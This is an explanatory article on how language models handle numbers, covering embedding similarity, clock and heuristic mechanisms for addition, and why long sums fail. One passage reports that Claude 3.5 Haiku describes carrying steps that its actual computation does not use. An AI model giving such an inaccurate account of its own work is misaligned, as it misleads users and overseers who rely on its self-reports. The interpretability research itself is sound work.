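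This is an upper limit, and a trained model may fall far short of it. But Sadeghi and colleagues also trained a network that recovered numbers of up to 200 digits from vectors with 1,608 entries, as long as neither the whole part nor the decimal part was longer than in training. Those vectors held only the number, while a sentence embedding also has to represent the rest of the text, but telling 2 from 20 takes very little space. Opitz and Michail's results also suggest that lack of space isn't the cause, since a model with 384-entry embeddings scored 69.7% and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with 4,096 entries, scored 68.8%.

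### A number can be present and barely affect the similarity

Suppose an embedding consists of a part for the surrounding text, with length 1, and a perpendicular part for the number, with length 0.1. A decoder could recover the number perfectly from the number part. But if two sentences have the same surrounding text, their cosine similarity is at least 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98, even if their number parts point in opposite directions.

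Giving the number more weight wouldn't be enough if the model stored it as waves. Take four equally strong waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The similarity of two numbers a and b is then

$$\tfrac14\left[\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a-b)}{2}+\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a-b)}{5}+\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a-b)}{10}+\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a-b)}{100}\right]$$

The cosine similarity is 0.28 for 347 and 348 but 0.95 for 347 and 357, because three of the four waves repeat after ten steps. Cosine similarity would therefore be misleading, even though a suitable probe could read the exact value from the same vectors. Real models give the waves different strengths, and it isn't clear how much of this pattern survives in a sentence embedding.

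To test whether a better comparison would help, Opitz and Michail trained a linear regression on the differences between embeddings. This raised the average score on new pairs only from 66.9% to 68.4%. The regression may have missed values stored as waves, as linear probes on token embeddings did, so the result doesn't show that the values are absent from the embeddings.

This problem is less severe for a language model that answers a question directly, because its later layers can attend to the number at the number's own position and have learned how to use it. A search program has only the final vector and a fixed formula.

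### Why "more than 15" is hard to express

Cosine similarity measures closeness, but "more than 15" sets a threshold. Both 16 and 90 meet it and 14 doesn't, even though 14 is much closer to 16 than 90 is. If training places a query for "over 15%" near "15%" because the words are alike, 14% will also be closer to the query than 20% is.

One can design vectors that avoid this. Represent each number n by (n/100, 1) and the question "more than 15" by (1, −0.15). Their dot product is n/100 − 0.15, which is positive exactly when n is greater than 15. The cosine similarities are:

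| Number | Cosine similarity to "more than 15" |
|---|---|
| 14 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.05 |
| 90 | 0.55 |

So cosine similarity can in principle rank the two answers correctly in every question that Deng and colleagues asked. But the correct answer 16 scores only 0.02 higher than the wrong answer 14, and 0.54 lower than the equally correct answer 90. In a real sentence embedding, the topic and wording also affect the score and can easily outweigh a difference of 0.02. This is why some of the search systems Fujimaki and Kato describe extract the quantities from each text and score them separately from the words.

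## How does a model add two numbers without writing out the steps?

Children learn to add 36 and 59 from right to left. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. A language model that has to answer immediately can't work in this order. In Llama 3, the numbers 36, 59 and 95 are single tokens, so the model has to produce both digits of the answer at once, after one pass through its layers.

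A model could conceivably memorise all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but models also get most of the roughly 500,000 sums with results below 1,000 right. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts researchers into two camps. One thinks that models have learned an algorithm, and the other that they combine heuristics, or rules of thumb. Both camps have evidence from experiments on model internals, and several of these experiments used the same models.

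### Rough size and remainders

Zhou and colleagues further trained GPT-2 XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of new questions correctly. They then used the logit lens to see what answer the model would give if it stopped after each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one, and later layers corrected it. If the model had recalled a memorised sum, the right answer would more likely have appeared all at once.

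They also measured how much each attention and MLP output added to the logit of every candidate number. For 15 + 93 = 108, some outputs raised the logits of all the numbers near 108. Others raised the logits of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2 or 10. For example, the MLP in layer 33 promoted even numbers, and the one in layer 45 promoted numbers ending in 8. These patterns consist of the same kinds of waves as the number embeddings, with slow waves for the rough size and fast ones for the remainders.

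To find out which waves the model needs, Zhou and colleagues filtered either the slow or the fast ones out of its attention and MLP outputs. They counted a wave as fast if its period was about 10 or less. Without any filtering, accuracy was 99.7%:

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

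When the slow waves were removed from the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100, whereas removing the fast waves from attention made it miss by less than 6. So the MLPs mainly supply the rough size of the answer, and attention supplies much of the information about remainders. The MLPs must contribute to the remainders too, because removing the fast waves from both did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

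The fast waves seem to come from the model's earlier training on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL on addition alone, starting from random weights, its outputs contained no prominent fast waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. Similarly, they found that GPT-2 small learned addition perfectly only when it started with embeddings from a model trained on text.

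### Adding the angles

Knowing that a model uses remainders doesn't explain how it gets the remainder of a sum from the remainders of two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that it uses the Clock algorithm, which other researchers had found in tiny networks trained on modular addition (addition that starts again from zero at a fixed limit, as the hours of the day do). On a clock with period T, the number a has the angle θₐ = 2πa/T. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles:

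$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b+\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

Here is 36 + 59 on the clock with period 10, where each mark is 36° from the next. Leaving out full turns, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 59 | 324° | 0.81 | −0.59 |
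| Sum, from the formulas | 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 |

The cosine of the sum is (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) = −1.00, and the two products in the sine cancel to give 0. The hand therefore points to 180°, the mark for 5, which is the last digit of 95. The two angles add up to 540°, or one and a half turns, but the hand's position doesn't show the full turn, which corresponds to the carried 1 in written addition. The model therefore has to get the tens digit from elsewhere. On the clock with period 100, for example, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the mark for 95.

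Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this mainly on GPT-J, which has 28 layers and answered 80.5% of the 10,000 sums correctly. They found that it works in three stages after reading the numbers:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last position.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert this helix into logits.

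To test whether the sum's helix matters, they repeated their patching test at the last position with a helix fitted to the sum. This raised the sum's logit, and in some layers the helix worked better than the 27 directions in which the real vectors vary most.

They also patched individual attention heads. Patching 20 of the 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of those 20 mainly carried the original two numbers, while five late heads took the sum from earlier MLPs and passed it to the output. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues found so much information about remainders in attention outputs, since a head can deliver a remainder that an MLP has already computed.

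The biggest gap in this account is how GPT-J would multiply the cosines and sines in the formulas. Each neuron in its MLPs only adds up its inputs and applies a non-linear function to the total. A non-linear function can produce a product, since (u + v)² contains the term 2uv, but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this step in the model. Even one-layer networks trained on modular addition can use different methods, so GPT-J may not use these exact formulas. The evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where inserting the sum's helix had less effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's different type of MLP lets it use additional methods.

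### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) came to a less tidy conclusion than the study by Zhou and colleagues from the same year. It examined individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. The researchers replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its value from a different problem and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each layer of the second half of the model were enough to reproduce most of its arithmetic behaviour.

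Plots of how strongly each of these neurons responds to every pair of numbers show that many follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron fires when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range, so it fires for 226 − 68 = 158. Other neurons respond to remainders, to patterns of digits, or to two equal numbers. Some respond to a property of only one number, such as whether the first is even, and pass this information to later layers. Each neuron raises the logit of 158 only slightly, but together they make it the most likely answer.

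A program assigned neurons to these types by comparing the problems that activated a neuron most with the problems its rule should cover. For each operation, 91% of the top neurons matched at least one type. Nikankin and colleagues tested the types in two ways:

- They set all the neurons of one type to zero. Average accuracy had been 95%, and it fell by 29 points on problems to which the rule applied. It fell by less on other problems.
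- They chose neurons for each problem separately, using only its numbers and result to work out which rules applied. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia, removing 25 per layer left it with almost no correct answers.

The first result makes sense if several rules support each answer, so that the others can partly make up for a missing one. The second result shows that the rules can predict which neurons a particular problem depends on.

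The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more neurons with matching rules, on average, than those it got right, so a shortage of rules doesn't seem to explain the errors. But in total, the matching neurons raised the right answer's logit slightly less on the problems it got wrong. Some neurons failed to fire when their rule applied, and others fired but raised that logit too little.

Nikankin and colleagues also looked at earlier versions of Pythia, saved during training, and found no sign that the heuristics had replaced some other method. The neurons took on their final roles gradually, and even in the earliest version that could do arithmetic well, removing the relevant neurons hurt its performance.

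### Two paths to 95

The best-known example comes from Anthropic. Lindsey and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, using the same method of tracing features with which they studied the capital of Texas. The features form two main paths:

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers | One near 36, one near 60 | One ends in 6, one ends in 9 |
| Their combination | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | 6 + 9 |
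| The sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The two paths combine near the end of the model. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so it gets the highest logit. Neither path contains the whole answer or has to carry a digit.

The features in the middle row work like entries in an addition table. This intermediate step is useful because a simple neuron can't fire for every pair that makes 15 without also firing for some wrong pairs. Such a neuron adds one contribution from each number and fires if the total is above a threshold. If it fires for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, the four contributions add up to more than twice the threshold. But 6 + 8 and 7 + 9 use the same four contributions, so the neuron must also fire for at least one of them, even though they make 14 and 16. The model can solve this by first detecting specific combinations such as 6 + 9 and then joining them in a later layer.

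When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the features for the number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still correct, so the rough-size path was still working. The final 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but this may be a coincidence, because suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, and 6 + 6 ends in 2.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in text that doesn't show a sum. In a list of scientific references, it was active where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. In a table of astronomical measurements, the 6 + 9 feature helped predict that a period that started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45.

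The model's explanation of how it adds is poor evidence of how it actually does so. Its explanation for 36 and 59 was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but Lindsey and colleagues found no such steps. Their method captures only part of what the model does, so it could have missed a carrying step, but the two paths they found can produce the answer without one. Nothing in training makes the explanation match the calculation. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add through whatever weight changes lower the training penalty.

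### Months, hours and word problems

A model also has to add when someone asks which month comes six months after August. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8, since August is the eighth month, gets 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and could find the answer by moving six places around it.

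The researchers located the part of the last position's vector that determines the result, which forms in the MLP of layer 18. When they copied this part from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14. Sometimes it answered 114, perhaps because questions about months never require a hundreds digit. Counting both kinds of answer, the model gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, and it never answered with a month. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 to a question about months, made the model answer "February". The same mechanism handled days of the week and hours of the day.

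This also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. It often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. When Feucht and colleagues took the internal result from questions the model had got wrong and copied it into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the right total (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases it had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month (here, June).

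In layer 18, 28 neurons, or 0.2% of those in the MLP, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within each group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the right place on a clock with that period. Two neurons handle odd and even numbers. Without them, the model gave more probability to the months just before and after the correct one.

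These neurons may also supply the multiplication that was missing from the Clock account. Llama has gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two values from the residual stream and multiplies them. In problems about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value mainly from the starting point and the other from the number to add. For example, one neuron multiplies a value that is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five by one that is high when the number of hours to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The angle formulas need products of this kind. In ordinary sums, however, all 28 neurons use both numbers to compute each value, so it's less clear how they form these products.

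Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that involve adding. They did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. It doesn't apply a general rule for remainders, because it does surprisingly badly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24.

A model's accuracy also depends on how the problem is written. Llama-3-8B solved 97% of a set of multiplications written as Python code, but only 75% of the same ones written as bare symbols. Either the model uses different neurons for each form, or it uses the same neurons less effectively for some forms. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this by ranking the neurons in three Llama models separately for symbols, code and word problems. The lists overlapped most among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

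The model kept almost all of its performance on addition and subtraction when a shared set of 100 to 500 neurons per layer was left intact and the other neurons in the later MLPs were replaced with average values. Removing the shared set quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. So the later layers seem to use largely the same neurons for all three forms. The neurons' roles were similar but not identical, and for addition, 54% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic types in all three forms.

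Naganna and colleagues then took sums that the model got wrong when they were written in symbols but right when they were written as code or word problems. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the answers. They conclude that failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from the use of separate circuits. The high percentage is weaker evidence for the first half of this conclusion than it seems, because those neurons were already promoting the right answer in the successful run. Copying them may supply that answer without repairing whatever went wrong earlier.

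A much smaller model shows this kind of reuse more completely. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "b = 17, b + 19", with totals starting again from zero at 59. A variant of an induction head looks up the number assigned to b, and an MLP then does the addition. The MLP receives almost the same vector whether the problem contains b or 17. When the researchers separated this adding part from the rest of the model and gave it every pair of numbers directly, it was right 99.94% of the time. The input to each of its neurons was almost exactly the sum of two waves, one for each number.

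### How far the accounts conflict

A wave and a heuristic can be two descriptions of the same neuron. Take a neuron that receives a wave with period 100 and fires when the wave is close to its peak:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(s-92)}{100}>0.95$$

where s is the sum. The cosine is above 0.95 within 18.2° of the peak, and each step is 3.6°, so the neuron fires for sums from 87 to 97. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a range heuristic, and Lindsey and colleagues might label it "the sum is near 92". With a period of 2, a similar neuron would detect even sums. The Fourier account describes what such neurons read and write, while the heuristics describe when they fire. Anthropic's diagram groups many of these responses into two paths. The 28 neurons in Llama connect these levels, because each fires periodically and writes to waves with the same period.

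The accounts differ on whether addition depends on a central step. In the Clock account, the model builds one representation of the sum and then converts it into an answer. In the bag of heuristics account, many rules independently raise the right answer's logit, so no central step is necessary. The experiments on months support a central step, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, because copying one small part of a vector transfers the whole result from one task to another.

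But the waves don't explain everything. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with fitted waves, they got about 75% of the performance they had with the real inputs. Feucht and colleagues had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal to change Llama's answers with waves alone. Some heuristics, such as the one for two equal numbers, also don't obviously fit the Clock account. Both accounts partly reflect what the researchers chose to look for, since Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of heuristics by hand and Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the periods to fit.

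For short sums, most of the evidence fits a single process in which the model combines rough sizes and remainders in a few MLP layers, using many neurons that each handle part of the problem. The steps that add angles can reasonably be called an algorithm, though not in the sense of a procedure that gives the right result for every input.

### Why the answer is usually exact

Each part of the process can be imprecise. If the last digit is right and the estimate of the sum is off by less than 5, the correct answer is the closest number to the estimate with that last digit. If Claude's estimate for 36 + 59 had been 89 instead of 92, 85 would have been closer than 95, and the answer would have been 10 too low.

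GPT-J makes this kind of mistake. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Zhou and colleagues found that most errors by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 were also multiples of 10, although they couldn't look inside those models.

Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute GPT-J's off-by-10 errors to the final conversion into logits. The logits contain a strong wave with period 10, so numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also get high scores. Smaller numbers generally get slightly higher scores too, which would explain why answers are more often too low than too high. A forgotten carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but they found that GPT-J didn't make this mistake more often when the last digits added up to more than 10.

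A simple calculation shows how uneven the protection is. Suppose four clocks, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, contribute equally to the logits, and each gives a candidate the cosine of its angular distance from the right answer. For 36 + 59, the totals are:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
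| 85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

A small error could make the model answer 85 instead of 95, but it would take a large one to make it answer 94. The model could also answer 195, because only the linear part of the helix distinguishes 195 from 95.

Even so, adding with waves is much more reliable than adding on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors, and the fit looked almost perfect (R² = 0.997). But when they used positions on that line to add numbers, they got fewer than 20% of sums with results below 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Using several waves also means that one bad reading doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks that choose an answer by majority vote among waves of different frequencies.

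A vote has no step that checks the result, though. Written addition works for any two numbers if each step is done correctly, but a language model gives the right answer only if that answer has the highest logit. Its margin over the other answers depends on what the model has learned about those particular numbers. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 98% of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and got about 200 wrong.

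## Why does addition fail on long numbers?

A model can add 36 and 59 in one step because the answer fits into one or two tokens. The answer to a 50-digit sum takes at least 17 tokens, and the model has to write the leftmost digits first, which people work out last when they add on paper.

### Carries move against the direction of writing

These two sums differ only in their last digit:

$$44{,}444+55{,}555=99{,}999$$

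$$44{,}444+55{,}556=100{,}000$$

In the second sum, 4 + 6 makes 10, so 1 carries into the next column. The digits there add up to 9, the carry makes this 10, and the same thing happens in every column up to the front. A model that writes from left to right must start with the first digit, which should be 9 or 1 depending on the last digits of both numbers.

A column passes on a carry it receives only if its own digits add up to 9. With 8 or less, the carry stops there, and with 10 or more, the column produces a carry anyway. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so about 10% of random columns do, and two neighbouring columns both do about 1% of the time. For most digits, a model only needs the next column to the right to work out the carry. But a random 100-digit sum has on average about ten columns that add up to 9, and one pair of neighbours that both do.

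Writing the answer from right to left would avoid the problem. As *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains, each answer digit then shows whether its column passed on a carry. For example, if a column's digits add up to 9, an answer digit of 0 means the column received a carry and passed it on, while a 9 means it did neither. The model would never have to look back more than one column.

Still, writing from left to right doesn't make addition impossible, because both numbers are in the prompt and a transformer could work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) shows that even small models can be made to do this. An AI agent designed extra attention heads and MLP neurons for two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and wrote them directly into the weights without training. In all ten attempts, the modified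 model got every test sum right, with 100 at each length up to 30 digits.

Ordinary training on sums of up to 12 digits gave much worse results. After training on 25,600 examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 91.5% of sums right at those lengths, 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits and none at 21 to 30 digits. Even the hand-designed weights can fail on a run of five to eight columns that each add up to 9. The chance that a run of five starts at any given column is 1 in 100,000, so random test sums almost never contain one.

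### How long a sum can models handle?

The most detailed test of commercial models is *AI-rithmetic*, by Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, published in February 2026. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. The models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025 or earlier. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models made a noticeable number of mistakes by 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, though even it sometimes failed to use code or miscopied the result.

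Newer models can add much longer numbers when they reason before answering. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested ten language models with up to 32,768 tokens for the reasoning and the answer together. Here is how many of 20 sums six of them got right at each length:

| Model | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
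| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the open-weight models' errors, and nine of Gemini's 13, occurred because the model ran out of tokens before it finished, not because of carries. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every answer with tokens to spare, and their wrong answers had between 1 and 637 wrong digits.

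The improvement seems to depend heavily on the reasoning. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B got only 26% of 35-digit sums right, according to *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026). Prompting it to work step by step lowered this to 14%, so written steps help only if the model carries them out correctly.

### Two common mistakes

Bie and colleagues found that two kinds of mistake account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had moved sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. If the second number moves one place to the right, the sum becomes

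$$5555550+123456=5679006$$

and an answer that begins with 567900 counts as a misalignment error. The researchers tried shifts of up to ten places in either direction and required the first six digits to match. A random answer would pass this test only about 0.002% of the time.

In a close-carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10, including any carry into that column. In 10 + 19 = 29, the last column adds up to 9, so an answer that starts with 3 is a close-carry error. In 11 + 19 = 30, the last column adds up to 10, so an answer that starts with 2 is also a close-carry error. The researchers looked only at the leftmost wrong digit. About a fifth of columns add up to 9 or 10, and in each case only one of the nine possible wrong digits matches the carry mistake, so a random wrong digit would be a close-carry error only about 2% of the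 time.

Close-carry errors and misalignments together made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini mostly misaligned the numbers. A close-carry error usually leaves most of the answer correct, whereas a misalignment can change nearly every digit.

The classification is based on the answers alone, so it doesn't show what happened inside the models. But Bie and colleagues found that a very simple formula describes the close-carry errors quite well. Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. Its chance of getting a sum with n close carries right is then

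$$P(\text{correct})=(1-p)^n$$

Since about 20% of columns are close carries, small error rates add up quickly:

| Length of the numbers | Close carries | Sums correct if p = 1% | Sums correct if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 75 digits | 15 | 86% | 46% |
| 100 digits | 20 | 82% | 36% |

To test the formula, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and chose p to match each model's error rate. If the errors are independent, the chance that a model handles i close carries correctly before its first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The observed distribution of first errors was often close to this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, probably because models are generally more accurate on the lowest digits.

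### Why commas help

Misalignment depends partly on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. The clearest evidence is an older experiment on GPT-3.5, whose tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left. Singh and Strouse gave the model eight solved examples and asked it to add numbers with seven to nine digits. It got 75.6% right when the numbers had no commas, and 97.8% right when they had thousands commas, which force the tokenizer to group digits from the right.

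One of their examples shows why the grouping matters:

| | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped from the left | 830, 208, 0 | 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 |
| Grouped from the right | 8, 302, 080 | 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 |

With commas, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. (In other sums, a group may also receive a carry.) Without commas, the answer has one digit more than the numbers being added, so its groups don't line up with their groups. The first group, 118, is 83 + 35, the sum of the first two digits of the tokens 830 and 352. The last digits of those tokens, 0 and 2, are added in the next group of the answer.

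If this explanation is right, grouping from the left should cause little trouble when the answer is as long as the longer number, because the groups then line up better. In those cases GPT-3.5 did about equally well with and without commas. When the answer was longer than both numbers, its accuracy without commas fell to 8.25%. Nearly all the wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Singh and Strouse found this surprising and don't explain it, but the fourth digit is the one that depends on the leftover digits, 0 and 2 in the example.

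Separators such as # worked about as well as commas, so the familiar look of commas isn't essential. Extra spaces didn't help, and neither did commas that grouped the digits from the left, so the benefit doesn't come from having more tokens to compute with. Commas also helped GPT-4, raising the March 2023 version's accuracy from 84.4% to 98.9%.

GPT-5 still showed a similar effect, adding more accurately when the number of digits was divisible by three. At those lengths, grouping from the left and from the right gives the same tokens, so the numbers are split as they would be with commas. At other lengths, each number ends in a token with only one or two digits. The size of the shifts also points to tokenization. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which group digits in threes, most often misaligned the numbers by three places, while Gemini and Gemma, which use single digits, usually misaligned them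 by one.

Single-digit tokens don't solve the problem, though. The models that use them made more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may actually help, but that some of the benefit is lost when a number contains tokens of different lengths. This would make sense if models have trouble matching positions in long rows of tokens, since a 90-digit number takes 90 single-digit tokens but only 30 three-digit tokens.

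Even when digits are grouped correctly, carrying between groups remains a problem. With commas, GPT-3.5 made only 25 mistakes in 1,300 sums. In 24 of them, the last digit of an answer token was off by one, and this is the digit that changes when a carry arrives from the group to its right.

### Looking one column ahead

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that such carry errors happen because a model uses only the next column to the right to determine whether a digit needs a carry. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry whatever the ones digits are, and the first digit of the answer must be 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the ones digits do. Under this hypothesis, the model doesn't use the ones digits when it predicts the first digit, so it can't reliably predict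 whether that digit is 3 or 4.

In general, let t be the sum of the digits in the next column. The carry from that column is either

$$\left\lfloor\frac{t}{10}\right\rfloor\quad\text{or}\quad\left\lfloor\frac{t+c_{\max}}{10}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and c_max is the largest carry the column could receive. If the two values agree, the model knows the carry. If they differ, it picks one at random. With two numbers, c_max is 1 and the values differ only for t = 9.

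To test this, the researchers gave Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which use single-digit tokens, 100 sums of each of five types. The last two columns show how often the first digit was right:

| Tens digits add up to | Carry from the ones? | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not 9, no carry | No | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 or less | Yes | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| 10 or more | Not specified | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
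| 9 | Yes | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |
| 9 | No | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |

Both models had trouble only when the tens digits added up to 9, as the hypothesis predicts. But they did too well on those sums to have ignored the ones digits completely. Suppose a model that ignores them guesses "carry" with probability g. It would get a fraction g of the sums in the fourth row right and 1 − g of those in the fifth, so the two accuracies would add up to 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral and 167% for Gemma. Similarly, when the models were about to write the first digit of the answer, a probe could identify the last digit less than 24% of the time, which is poor but better than the 10% expected from guessing.

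The overall accuracy is weaker evidence for one-digit lookahead than it first appears. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that one-digit lookahead should get the first digit right (18 + 0.5)/19 = 97.4% of the time, because 18 of the 19 possible sums of two digits settle the carry. Gemma scored 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%, or 98.0% and 97.5% with a solved example in the prompt. But the calculation treats all 19 sums as equally likely, and two random digits add up to 9, the only sum that leaves the carry unsettled, 10% of the time. Guessing in those cases would give only 95% accuracy. The models' higher scores with an example again suggest that they use some information from farther right.

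The hypothesis also explains why adding more numbers is harder. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so the carry into the next column is uncertain whenever the column's digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. The predicted accuracy for the first digit falls to 87.8% with four numbers and 55.5% with ten. When the prompt included a solved example, the two models' accuracy followed this decline fairly closely, though it was lower than predicted with eight or more numbers.

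Llama 3 8B writes three digits at a time and added three-digit numbers reliably. It struggled with six-digit numbers, where the answer takes two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the hundreds digits add up to 9, and a carry from the tens makes 10, so 1 carries into the last digit of the first token. Llama often got that digit wrong on sums like this. GPT-3.5's errors with commas were in the same place. Baeumel and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters, so larger ones may look farther ahead.

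### A carry that is almost a whole number

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose instead that a model takes all the columns to the right into account, but imprecisely. They define the carry potential Φ of a column by adding up the digit sums r of the columns to its right, each divided by a further factor of 10:

$$\Phi=\frac{r_1}{10}+\frac{r_2}{100}+\frac{r_3}{1000}+\dots$$

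Rounding Φ down gives the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the ones digits to 11. The carry potential of the hundreds column is therefore

$$\Phi=\frac{14}{10}+\frac{11}{100}=1.51$$

so the carry is 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and with the carry the first digit of the answer is 6. (The full answer is 651.)

According to Wen and colleagues, the model estimates Φ with some error ε and then rounds the estimate down. This is why they call their account noisy quantization. If ε follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of a wrong carry is

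$$P(\text{error})=Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)+Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, and Q(z) is the chance that a normally distributed value lies more than z standard deviations above its mean. The first term covers estimates that fall below Φ rounded down to a whole number, and the second covers those that reach the next whole number.

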